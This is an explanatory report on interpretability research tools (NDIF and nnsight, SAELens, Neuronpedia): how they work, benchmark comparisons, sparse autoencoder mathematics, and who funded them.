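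Two of NDIF's pages differ on who may use the service. *The Fabric* limits use of the NSF-funded computers to teaching and research by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The sign-up page, where NDIF offers a free key, describes all the models as open for public use. Anyone can run nnsight on their own machines, and NDIF's server code is public, so another institution could set up its own service.

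The sign-up page mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offers to load other models on request, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The selection changes, and NDIF keeps a current list on its status page.

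An unofficial mirror of NDIF's home page lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". Presumably the hot models stay loaded, while NDIF loads warm ones into memory on request. If so, users of the largest models, who benefit most from the service, sometimes have to wait for them to load.

People who do not write code can use Workbench, a website that runs experiments on NDIF's models. NDIF (2025) announced Workbench's public beta on 10 October 2025 and presented it as a way to explore a model with 405 billion parameters.

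### Do researchers need larger models?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the literature to measure how far interpretability research lagged behind available models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and removed surveys, papers without experiments, papers from before 2019 and papers that studied only closed or custom-built models. For each of the remaining 184, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

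Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available by then. The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

The direction of these results is believable, but the exact figures are less certain because the sample reflects what one team of reviewers chose to cite, and the researchers had to estimate missing MMLU scores for some older models from models of similar size. More importantly, the survey doesn't show why people chose small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, whose software addresses engineering obstacles, suggested that such obstacles may be part of the reason. But small models are also easier to analyze and, as Nanda had argued, are enough for many problems. Some of these researchers would probably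 have stayed with GPT-2 even if a larger model had been free.

Usage figures could help settle this, but NDIF publishes few. According to the mirrored home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or nnsight. NDIF asks researchers to email when they publish, so it may have missed some. The total also includes papers by people who ran nnsight on their own computers, perhaps on small models. It is good evidence that researchers use the library, but it doesn't reliably show how many have used the shared service to study models they could not run themselves.

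### How fast are nnsight and NDIF?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared nnsight with three other libraries on the same machine, a server with four H100 processors. Two of the libraries, baukit and pyvene, also attach hooks to existing PyTorch models, and the other was TransformerLens. The researchers timed how long each took to load a model and then to do activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts like the one about John and Mary. The average times, in seconds, were:

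| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma 7B | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the parameters to its own format. The researchers called the patching times comparable, which is fair for the two larger models, but on GPT2-XL TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others. These differences would matter little to someone who loads a model once and works with it for hours, and the researchers advised choosing a library by its features. All these times predate version 3 of TransformerLens.

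The second test compared running nnsight on a reserved server with sending the same work to NDIF. It used OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta, in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the reserved server, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the service had already loaded the models. For the patching itself, NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay, and the remote run was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF still has to load each model, but one load serves everyone who uses the model afterwards. Users may also have to wait when the service is busy.

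In the last comparison, the researchers tested NDIF against Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a large model. They ran private copies of both on one server with a single processor, over a network connection of about 60 megabytes a second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. A Petals user has to download an activation to change it, edit it locally and send it back. NDIF saves time, as Garcon did, by doing this work on the server. It can also calculate the logit difference there, so only a few numbers cross the network.

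### Could a lab offer this for a production model?

NDIF serves only open-weight models, so it gives no access to the internals of production models. The OpenAI model it hosts, gpt-oss-20B, is also open-weight.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledged this as a key limitation. To address it, they encouraged commercial providers to build the same kind of access into their products, so that outside researchers could run interventions on a production model while its parameters stayed on the company's servers. They considered this technically feasible even for companies that must keep their parameters secret.

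A company would have to restrict the service heavily, however. nnsight lets users read both the input and the output of any part of a model. Many of those parts only multiply their input by a matrix W, so that y = Wx. If a user collects as many independent inputs as the matrix has columns, puts them side by side in a matrix X and does the same with the outputs in Y, she can solve for the parameters:

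W = Y X⁻¹

For a matrix with 16,384 columns, this takes at least 16,384 tokens, which is a small amount of text. Repeating the procedure across the model would reveal most of what the company wanted to hide. To prevent this, the company could limit which activations users may read or return only summaries of them, such as a logit difference. Researchers could still do useful work under those limits, but they would have much less freedom than NDIF gives them on Llama.

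No lab is publicly known to have accepted the proposal. A lab could also run a copy of NDIF for its own staff, since the code is free to use. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle because the staff already have access to the parameters, but there is no public evidence that any lab has done this.

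## How do SAELens and Neuronpedia work?

TransformerLens and nnsight let a researcher read any activation inside a model, but she still has to work out what it means. In Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, the residual stream at each position consists of 2,304 numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A single number may rise for both French text and closing brackets, while the model represents one concept across hundreds of numbers.

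A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a model's activation using a set of learned features. There are more features than the activation has dimensions, but only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing. They use SAELens to train and run SAEs, and Neuronpedia to find out what the features respond to.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

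f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W_enc detects one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction, a vector with as many entries as the input activation. The approximation x̂ is the constant b_dec plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to reduce a loss with two parts:

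L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first part is the squared error of the approximation. The second is a penalty on the feature activations, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce x by using thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers.

In a small example, the activation is x = (3, 0.2) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.5 for each feature, b_dec is zero and λ is 1. The encoder computes 2.5, −0.3 and −3.5, and ReLU leaves f = (2.5, 0, 0). The approximation is then (2.5, 0), the squared error is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and the loss is 0.29 + 2.5 = 2.79. If the first feature were 3 instead of 2.5, the error would fall to 0.04 but the penalty would rise to 3, raising the loss to 3.04. The penalty is meant to keep few features active, and here only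 one is, but it also makes that feature weaker than it should be, a side effect researchers call shrinkage.

SAEs for Gemma 2 2B commonly have 16,384 features, about seven times the activation's width of 2,304. Each matrix then has 2,304 × 16,384 = 37,748,736 entries. The two matrices and the biases come to about 75.5 million parameters, or 302 megabytes at 32 bits each. That is small compared with the model, but one SAE covers only one place in one layer. A set of 26 SAEs, one for the residual stream after each of the model's layers, would take up 7.9 gigabytes.

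PAIR, a research group at Google, mapped 16,384 such features and used a language model to label the clusters. Many of the features concerned programming, which probably reflects the text Google used to train the model they came from.

### Newer types of SAE

The penalty in the formula above is the old way to keep features inactive. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes seven types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features.

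| Type | How it limits active features | The developers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalizes the sum of feature activations | Legacy; good for learning |
| Gated | Penalizes a separate gate that switches features on, which reduces shrinkage | Legacy |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest features for each token | Legacy |
| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of k features per token across a batch | State of the art, easy to train |
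| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes anything below it | State of the art, harder to train |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Also requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation alone | State of the art, needs some expertise |
| Matching pursuit | Picks one feature at a time and subtracts it before picking the next | For research; can be 10 to 100 times slower |

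The features a BatchTopK SAE keeps for one text depend on the other texts in the batch, which is a practical problem after training. SAELens therefore saves the trained SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, whose fixed thresholds give the same result for a text regardless of the rest of the batch.

SAELens includes two JumpReLU recipes from frontier labs. One is Google DeepMind's original version, which the SAELens developers found works best with at least 2 billion tokens of training text. The other is an easier version from Anthropic, with settings chosen to match Anthropic's own. The developers could copy both recipes because the labs had published them, so their inclusion doesn't show that either lab trains its SAEs with SAELens.

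### Training, sharing and attaching an SAE

The example in the training guide uses a very small one-layer model trained on children's stories. The SAE learns 16,384 features from the 1,024 numbers that the model's MLP outputs for each token. Training takes 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, about 123 million tokens in all.

SAELens streams the text from Hugging Face, so training can start before the whole dataset has downloaded. It runs the text through the model and collects the activations at one named hook point. Neighbouring tokens in a document have similar activations, which can make training worse, so SAELens fills a buffer with activations, shuffles it, trains on half of them, tops it up with new ones and shuffles again. It also raises the penalty gradually over the first 1,500 steps, because a heavy penalty at the start can produce dead features, which never activate on any text.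 The developers estimate that one A100 graphics processor can usually train a decent SAE for a real language model in a few hours.

A researcher who wants to try many settings can store the activations and reuse them instead of running the model each time. The small example needs about 503 gigabytes of disk space at 32 bits per number, and 2 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B would need about 18 terabytes.

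SAELens saves a trained SAE with a file that records the training settings, and can upload both to Hugging Face. Anyone can then load the SAE by giving the function `SAE.from_pretrained` the name of the collection and the name of the SAE within it. The example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* loads an SAE for layer 12 from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind published for Gemma 2. Contributors can write small conversion programs for SAEs from other training software, so a researcher can compare SAEs from several groups with the same code.

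To run a model with an SAE attached, the user loads the model as a `HookedSAETransformer`, an extension of TransformerLens' `HookedTransformer`. When the model reaches the chosen layer, SAELens replaces the activation x with the approximation x̂. The feature activations have their own hook point, so the user can delete or change a feature like any other activation.

Because x̂ is never exactly x, attaching an SAE changes the model's output a little even if the user leaves every feature alone. SAELens has an option to add the missing part back:

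x = W_dec f + b_dec + error

With this option, the model behaves as it did originally until the user intervenes. Setting one feature to zero removes that feature's direction times its activation and leaves everything else at that layer unchanged. However, the error term may contain information that the model depends on, and the user can't interpret that information with the SAE.

Most people train SAEs on a model's raw activations, so an SAE may fail if TransformerLens has processed the model's weights during loading. The SAELens developers advise users to load the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`.

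### From Bloom's training code to version 6

SAELens began as the code that Joseph Bloom used to train SAEs. Neuronpedia still hosts an early set of his SAEs, which covers every residual stream layer of GPT-2 small. David Chanin then turned the code into an installable package, `sae_lens`, with automatic releases, according to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog. The project's current suggested citation credits Bloom, Chanin, Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong, and its label, "bloom2024saetrainingcodebase", reflects the project's origin as training code.

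Version 6 of SAELens was a large rewrite. Earlier versions used one long list of settings for every type of SAE, including settings that had no effect on the type the user had chosen. Now each type has its own class and settings. The developers also removed options no longer in use, such as "ghost grads", a technique for reviving dead features. Loading an SAE now returns only the SAE; earlier versions also returned a settings table and a list of how often each feature activates. The migration guide lists this change first because the developers expect most users to load SAEs that someone else has trained.

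They also separated SAE training from the code that runs the language model, so the trainer now accepts activations from any source, including image models.

TransformerLens is still the recommended backend for language models. Users can also train directly on a Hugging Face model, but must then use Hugging Face's layer names (`transformer.h.1` instead of `blocks.1.hook_resid_post`, for example). A trained SAE needs only a vector of the right length, so it also works on activations from nnsight or ordinary PyTorch hooks. Gemma 3, which `HookedTransformer` does not support, runs through the new `TransformerBridge`. The SAELens guide labels this route a beta, but the guide apparently predates April 2026, when Larson announced the finished version 3 of TransformerLens.

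### How Neuronpedia makes a dashboard

An SAE identifies its features only by number, so someone has to look at when a feature activates to find out what it represents. Neuronpedia collects this evidence on a page called a feature dashboard.

The first step is to run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and record where each feature activates. For a set of SAEs on Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia used about 122 million tokens (238,145 prompts of 512 tokens) from two collections of chatbot conversations. For an older set on Llama 3.1 8B, it used about 3 million tokens (24,576 prompts of 128 tokens) from a general collection of web and other text. More text gives more examples of rare features. A feature that activates once in a million tokens would turn up about 122 times in the larger sample and three times in the smaller.

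The dashboard shows the texts in which the feature was most active, with the tokens highlighted, and a plot of how often it activates and how strongly. It also lists the output words that the feature promotes. These come from the parameters alone. If d is the feature's direction and W_U is the unembedding, the model's last matrix, then

scores = W_U d

gives the amount by which the feature raises or lowers each word's score. This calculation leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature, so it is more reliable near the end of the model than near the beginning.

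Finally, a language model writes a short explanation of the feature. One of Neuronpedia's methods, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the model 24 tokens around each peak in the feature's activation, the token at the peak, and the ten words that the feature promotes most. Neuronpedia based this method on one that Anthropic used for its own features. Another, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, is a modified version of an older OpenAI method that gives the model a list of tokens, each with the feature's activation on it.

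The promoted words help because some features relate more to the next word than to the text so far. A feature that prepares the model to output "Paris" might activate after "the Louvre is in" and after "the capital of France is". The highlighted tokens would be "in" and "is", and an explainer that used only those tokens might describe the feature as one for short function words. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, listed better recognition of such features as one advantage of the new method when he announced it in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025).

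Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite explained feature 46,012 in layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B as "for and let loops with j". Neuronpedia displayed this precise-sounding explanation although nobody had scored it. Such explanations are based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly, so they may not describe what it does when it activates weakly. Visitors can type in their own text to see whether the feature activates on it, or have another model write a second explanation.

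EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that machine-written explanations were similar to human-written ones. Open-weight models wrote reasonably good explanations, though somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. For 50 million features, the earlier methods would cost over $6 million and Llama about $43,000. A site as large as Neuronpedia is affordable only at something like the lower price.

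### Search, steering and the API

Visitors to Neuronpedia can search for features by describing a topic or entering a text. For a topic, the site looks for feature explanations with a similar meaning. For a text, it runs the text through a model and lists the most active features. The second method works even when a feature's machine-written explanation is wrong.

Visitors can also steer some of the models. Each SAE feature has a direction, so the site offers millions of candidate vectors. A visitor picks a vector d and a strength α, and the server replaces x with x + αd while the model writes its answer. Programmers can use all of these functions through an API, which Neuronpedia has offered since March 2024 and describes as the first of its kind.

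In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek V4 Flash, and more than five terabytes of data. All 40 are open-weight.

The number of features is less clear. The home page offers a search of 50 million features, but Neuronpedia had already reported more than 60 million in March 2025 and, in its January 2026 newsletter, more than 64 million in a single new collection from Google DeepMind. The home page may count only the features its search covers, or it may be out of date. If the site has kept its older data, the total is probably above 120 million.

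### From a game to a research platform

Neuronpedia started as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, before SAEs became popular. Ecosyste.ms dates Neuronpedia's code repository to 21 June 2023. Lin, who built the site, was a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup. He used data and code from OpenAI and data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's earlier collection of texts that activate neurons. William Saunders advised him informally.

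Lin then turned the work into a game. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players looked at the texts that activated a neuron, proposed an explanation and received a score. The game had pixel art, leaderboards and a shop for virtual items. It collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. A language model gave the scores, so they measure how well an explanation worked for that model, not necessarily whether it was right.

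Lin came to think that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under Bloom's direction, he closed it and began to build tools for SAE researchers. The change made sense because the game had produced thousands of explanations, while a single set of SAEs for one model can have hundreds of thousands of features. By March 2025, the site held more than 50 million explanations, nearly all of which must have come from machines.

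On 31 March 2025, Lin released Neuronpedia as open source along with four terabytes of data. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and features. They can also replace the part that runs the model with their own software, as long as it answers requests in the same format. Lin's announcement shows that a lab could put the Neuronpedia interface on top of a production model without revealing anything to outsiders, but there is no public evidence that a lab has done it.

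### Doubts about SAEs

Both tools were developed around SAEs, and researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures and found that improvements on the usual technical measures did not reliably lead to better results in practical uses. Its co-authors include Lin, Bloom and Chanin, who helped build the two tools. Neuronpedia also hosts AxBench, a Stanford steering benchmark on which, according to its title, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants SAEs mainly for steering, but less so for someone who uses them to discover what a model represents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, who work with the company for a limited time, still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and proposed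 a new kind. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced that SAELens had added artificial data with about 16,000 known features, so that users can check whether an SAE recovers the right ones. Both projects now also support methods other than SAEs. The page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection that includes SAEs and transcoders (which use a few active features to predict a model layer's output from its input), lists SAELens as the library for loading it. Neuronpedia now accepts transcoders, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and vectors that users supply, and it has a separate tool for browsing more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

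### Neuronpedia's backends

When a visitor tests a feature on new text or steers a model, Neuronpedia has to run the model while they wait. At first, its servers used TransformerLens to run the models and SAELens to compute the features, so the site could run only models that someone had rewritten for TransformerLens.

In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia was using nnsight for several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. They also credited nnterp, the naming package for nnsight. They did not explain the switch in detail, but the timing suggests they chose nnsight because it works on a model's original code, which TransformerLens did not do until version 3, three months later. SAELens, Decode Research's other tool, also worked with nnsight.

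On 31 August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, a backend he had built to run all of Neuronpedia's public services (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). By default, it runs models on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models to many users at high speed.

Speed matters for large-scale research as well as for a website. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave the example of collecting activations on 3 billion tokens, which takes almost a year at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire wanted tens of thousands of tokens per second for work on very large models and reached that speed with SGLang, a program similar to vLLM. But the methods that make such programs fast also make activations hard to collect. For example, the server processes tokens from many users together and lets new requests join as others finish, so software that saves activations has to track whose text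 each row belongs to.

According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, while interp-engine lets users read and change activations at 34 points. The points have the same names in every model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. With nnsight, consistent naming comes from a separate library, nnterp.

Lin compared interp-engine with Hugging Face's standard library on DeepSeek V4 Flash. He reported that interp-engine produced the same output about seven times faster in a demonstration of the Jacobian Lens, Anthropic's method for reading which concepts are present at each token. He also claimed over 40 times the throughput, the total amount of text the server processes per second. Throughput can improve more than the speed of a single answer because vLLM is good at handling many requests together.

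These figures come from the developer. His announcement does not specify the graphics processors or the number of simultaneous requests, and the full results are in a separate file. The comparison also favors interp-engine, because Hugging Face's library is designed more for ease of use and broad support than for serving many users quickly. A comparison with nnsight, which Neuronpedia had been using, would better show how much the new backend improved performance. Still, a large gain is plausible, since vLLM is designed to serve many users quickly.

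vLLM is fast, but it has its own code for each model family, so its results can differ from the original model's, a problem TransformerLens also has. Lin compared interp-engine's outputs with those of Hugging Face's library and other interpretability software on more than 50 models. He reported that the comparisons exposed several wrong outputs in other engines, which he and his collaborators helped to fix. His announcement did not name the engines or describe the faults, so researchers cannot tell from it whether their past results were affected. His claim is consistent with inaccuracies that TransformerLens users had reported for years, and others can rerun the public comparison scripts.

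## Who paid for the tools?

A four-year US government award funds NDIF and, through it, nnsight. The developers of TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia have relied mostly on charitable funders concerned about advanced AI, and several of their grants covered only a few months. Money from the labs is harder to trace. Neuronpedia names Anthropic as a supporter, and Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, has directed other people's donations to two of the tools.

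### The federal award for NDIF and nnsight

In 2024, NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to establish NDIF, with the computer scientist David Bau as principal investigator. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* reproduces the project's official description, which lists the shared computing service, an open-source library for writing experiments, and a training program run with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. The library is evidently nnsight. Its first version came out seven months before the award began, so NSF paid only for its further development.

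The $9 million is a planned total, which NSF commits in stages. According to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal award data, NSF had legally committed $6,191,643 (69% of the total) by 12 August 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, so it was then about a third of the way through. The HigherGov figure is more than a year old, and NSF may have committed more since.

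The government may also be contributing more than the $9 million. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes DeltaAI, the cluster planned for NDIF, as part of NSF's wider computing portfolio, so NDIF didn't have to buy a supercomputer out of its own award.

Bau's lab also received charitable money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting language models, apparently in November 2022. It later recommended another $1,095,017 over two years for the same research. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) lists a further grant of $116,072. Bau was also one of many recipients who shared $16.6 million in April 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning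 Systems* (2022), which does not list individual shares.

Open Philanthropy described the two large grants as support for Bau's research and did not mention nnsight or NDIF, so they should not count as funding for the service. The first version of nnsight appeared during the two years of the 2022 grant, so some of that money may have paid people who worked on it, but the dates alone do not prove this.

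### TransformerLens and regranting

Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $70,000 to Nanda for his independent research on interpretability. He wrote TransformerLens while he was independent, so the grant probably covered some of the time he spent on it.

The best-documented grant for the library itself dates from 2025. Bryce Meyer, who maintained TransformerLens by then, asked for funding on Manifund to finish the code that became version 3. He needed $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. His full target of $30,000, sometimes mistaken for the size of the grant, would have let him manage the project for the rest of 2025. Nanda provided $13,000, and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, added what he called a small donation. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year, but he did not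 name the source.

Nanda was working at DeepMind when he made this grant, but he made it as a regrantor. Manifund describes regranting as a donor giving budgets to individuals, who choose the recipients guided by the donor's aims. This lets a donor who knows little about interpretability rely on someone who knows the field well. Manifund planned budgets of $100,000 or more for its 2025 regrantors and looked for people with a record of spotting good projects early.

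Nanda's public Manifund account, *Neel Nanda*, lists six deposits from "Manifund Bank" totaling $627,617. He can give this money away but cannot withdraw it for himself. The account does not identify the original donors, and nothing in it suggests that DeepMind is one of them.

He gave $19,800 to TransformerLens and SAELens together, about 3% of those deposits. He gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI and $55,000 to a single research project on improving SAEs. The tools' maintainers asked for small amounts, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that he thought the tools were less important.

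### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Chen made the first grant to Neuronpedia in 2023, when it was still a game. He gave Johnny Lin $2,500 from his regranting budget to reward him for building a working site before asking for money. Chen estimated that three to four weeks of software engineering of that quality would have cost $10,000 to $20,000. Lin's own Manifund account, *Johnny Lin*, shows the money. Lin also received a three-month grant of about $25,000 from "EV", presumably Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several grantmaking funds.

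By 9 February 2024, Lin had spent all of it and was paying for the site himself. He wrote in his Manifund request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, that he was working more than 70 hours a week and did all the programming, design and fundraising. He asked for $250,000 for a year, which he called close to the minimum. About $90,000 would go to taxes. He budgeted $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and the rest for his living costs.

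Lin had just applied to OpenAI, which had a program of "fast grants" for outside safety research, and to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports work on large-scale risks, including those from AI. The LTFF agreed to support him, but he did not give the amount in his update.

Joseph Bloom's association with Neuronpedia seems to have coincided with much larger sums. In a later application, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom reported that projects associated with Bloom had received more than $500,000 in twelve months through Decode Research and Neuronpedia. They did not itemize the total, so it may include research as well as software. The LTFF had separately given Bloom $50,000 in February 2023, before SAELens existed. The fund's report for that period, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the grant as a six-month stipend to study decision transformers,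 which are trained to choose actions.

In 2025, Nanda gave $6,800 to SAELens and related work, the full amount requested. He explained in Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* that he had asked David Chanin to apply. Curt Tigges, the main person at Decode with a research background, had decided to leave, and Nanda wanted another researcher to work alongside Lin. Small donations from the public seem to have contributed very little, since the fundraising page *Decode* lists only one donor, Chanin.

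Neuronpedia's other supporters are known mainly from acknowledgements. When Lin released the code in March 2025, he thanked the LTFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team, among others. In October 2026, Neuronpedia named Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund as supporters. Neither list gives amounts or terms.

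### The dashboards for Gemma Scope

Bloom, Tigges and Lin of Decode Research applied on Manifund for a grant to give every feature in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection a page on Neuronpedia. They planned 40 million dashboards, each with a machine-written explanation, and had already produced about 8 million. They expected to spend the whole grant on computing.

Nanda, whose team at DeepMind had produced Gemma Scope, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of the project. The parties had agreed on an amount beforehand, but the application does not include it. Nanda's account shows no payment for the project, so another donor may have paid, the money may have been sent another way, or the grant may not have gone ahead.

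Explaining 40 million features would cost around $35,000 at the price EleutherAI reported for explanations written by Llama 3.1. Running Gemma and the SAEs over enough text to make the dashboards would cost extra.

Lin's first version of the application contained few details. Chen supported it but asked for more transparency. Lin replied that he had been "semi-concerned" that the application might reveal specifics DeepMind wanted kept private. He then decided that secrecy made no sense because Gemma Scope was already public, and he added the details and links.

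Lin withheld information from potential donors because he guessed that a lab might prefer it, and he corrected this as soon as someone asked. There is no sign that DeepMind had asked him to withhold anything. The episode was minor, but it shows how working closely with a lab can make an outside developer cautious even without instructions.

### The grants by date

The table includes research grants to the people who made the tools, because the grants may have paid for some of the development. Some dates are approximate because the funder or recipient gave no exact date.

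| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Bau's lab | Open Philanthropy | Unstated share of $16,604,737 | Interpretability research | Good Ventures |
| Probably 2022 | Nanda | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | Independent research | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Bau's lab | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 over two years | Research on language models | Open Philanthropy |
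| After November 2022 | Bau's lab | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 over two years | Research on language models | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | Bloom | LTFF | $50,000 for six months | Research on decision transformers | Bergal and colleagues |
| 2023 | Neuronpedia | Chen, as regrantor | $2,500 | Reward for the first version | Manifund |
| 2023 | Neuronpedia | "EV" | About $25,000 | Early development | Manifund |
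| September 2023 | Bau's lab | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 | Interpretability research | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | Neuronpedia | LTFF | Not stated | Support for the platform | Manifund |
| May 2024 | NDIF and nnsight | NSF | $9 million over four years | Service, library and training | NSF; dates from HigherGov |
| 2025 | TransformerLens | Nanda, as regrantor | $13,000 for two months | Work on version 3 | Manifund |
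| 2025 | SAELens | Nanda, as regrantor | $6,800 | SAELens and related projects | Manifund |
| Undated | Neuronpedia | Nanda expected to fund part | Not stated; payment unconfirmed | Gemma Scope dashboards | Manifund |
| By October 2026 | Neuronpedia | Anthropic | Not stated | Named as a supporter | Neuronpedia |

### Four years or two months

The NSF award averages $187,500 a month over 48 months, while Nanda's grant to TransformerLens was $6,500 a month for two months. The two grants paid for very different work, since NDIF has to run a national service and train its users, while Meyer mainly had to write code. But the length of each grant also affected what the project could attempt. Bau could plan to hire people for several years, whereas Meyer could plan to reach a test version before needing more money.

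Some of the charitable funders had little financial security themselves. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve in July 2023 and had been spending about $1 million a month that spring. The fund had put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard and could not promise anyone four years of support.

These funders were also not fully independent of one another. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so a project with grants from both could depend heavily on one source. The LTFF was trying to reduce this share, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that it had distanced itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023 (*May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024).

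Zhang and colleagues also announced a somewhat higher bar for grants in mechanistic interpretability, because the field had become easier to fund and more organizations were hiring. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent SAE researchers the fund had supported. These changes could leave the maintainers of public tools worse off. Charitable funders may reasonably conclude that the field needs their money less as labs hire more interpretability researchers, but lab salaries do not fund bug fixes in TransformerLens.

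Federal money has its own risks, such as a change in policy. When NSF announced the NDIF award, its program director connected the project with the White House executive order on AI then in force. The next administration revoked that order in January 2025, but HigherGov still listed the award as ongoing that August.

### Does lab money steer the tools?

Anthropic is the only frontier lab on Neuronpedia's current list of supporters. The list does not describe the support, which could be cash, computing or both. Lin did not mention Anthropic in his March 2025 acknowledgements, which suggests that its support began or grew after that. He did mention OpenAI's Superalignment team, but it is unclear whether the team provided funding. Lin had applied to OpenAI for a grant, but he had also used its data and code, and he was thanking collaborators and advisers as well as donors.

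A lab can have good reasons to support a public tool. Its researchers want other people to test and extend their work, and Neuronpedia lets anyone do so without writing code. The lab's funding benefits everyone, including its competitors and critics. Because Neuronpedia is open source, someone else could set up a copy if a lab withdrew its support or made unreasonable demands, though they would have to pay for the servers.

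A less favorable view is that a small organization that needs new funding every year cannot easily refuse a lab's requests, and may anticipate them, as Lin did with the Gemma Scope application. A lab could mainly influence how the organization spends its engineering time. Lin wrote in 2025 that engineering resources limited how many collaborations Neuronpedia could take on. Work on one group's release therefore delays work on another's.

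Neuronpedia's home page in October 2026 gives this worry some support. Of the nine releases it featured, three came from Anthropic, two from participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme and two from Google DeepMind. But the labs also publish much of the research that visitors want to explore, and DeepMind's releases were featured even though it was not a named supporter. Most of the releases further down the page came from universities, independent researchers and smaller organizations. One of them, AxBench, reported results unfavorable to SAEs, a method in which both Anthropic and DeepMind had invested heavily, so a site that chose its material to please the labs would have had a reason to leave it out.

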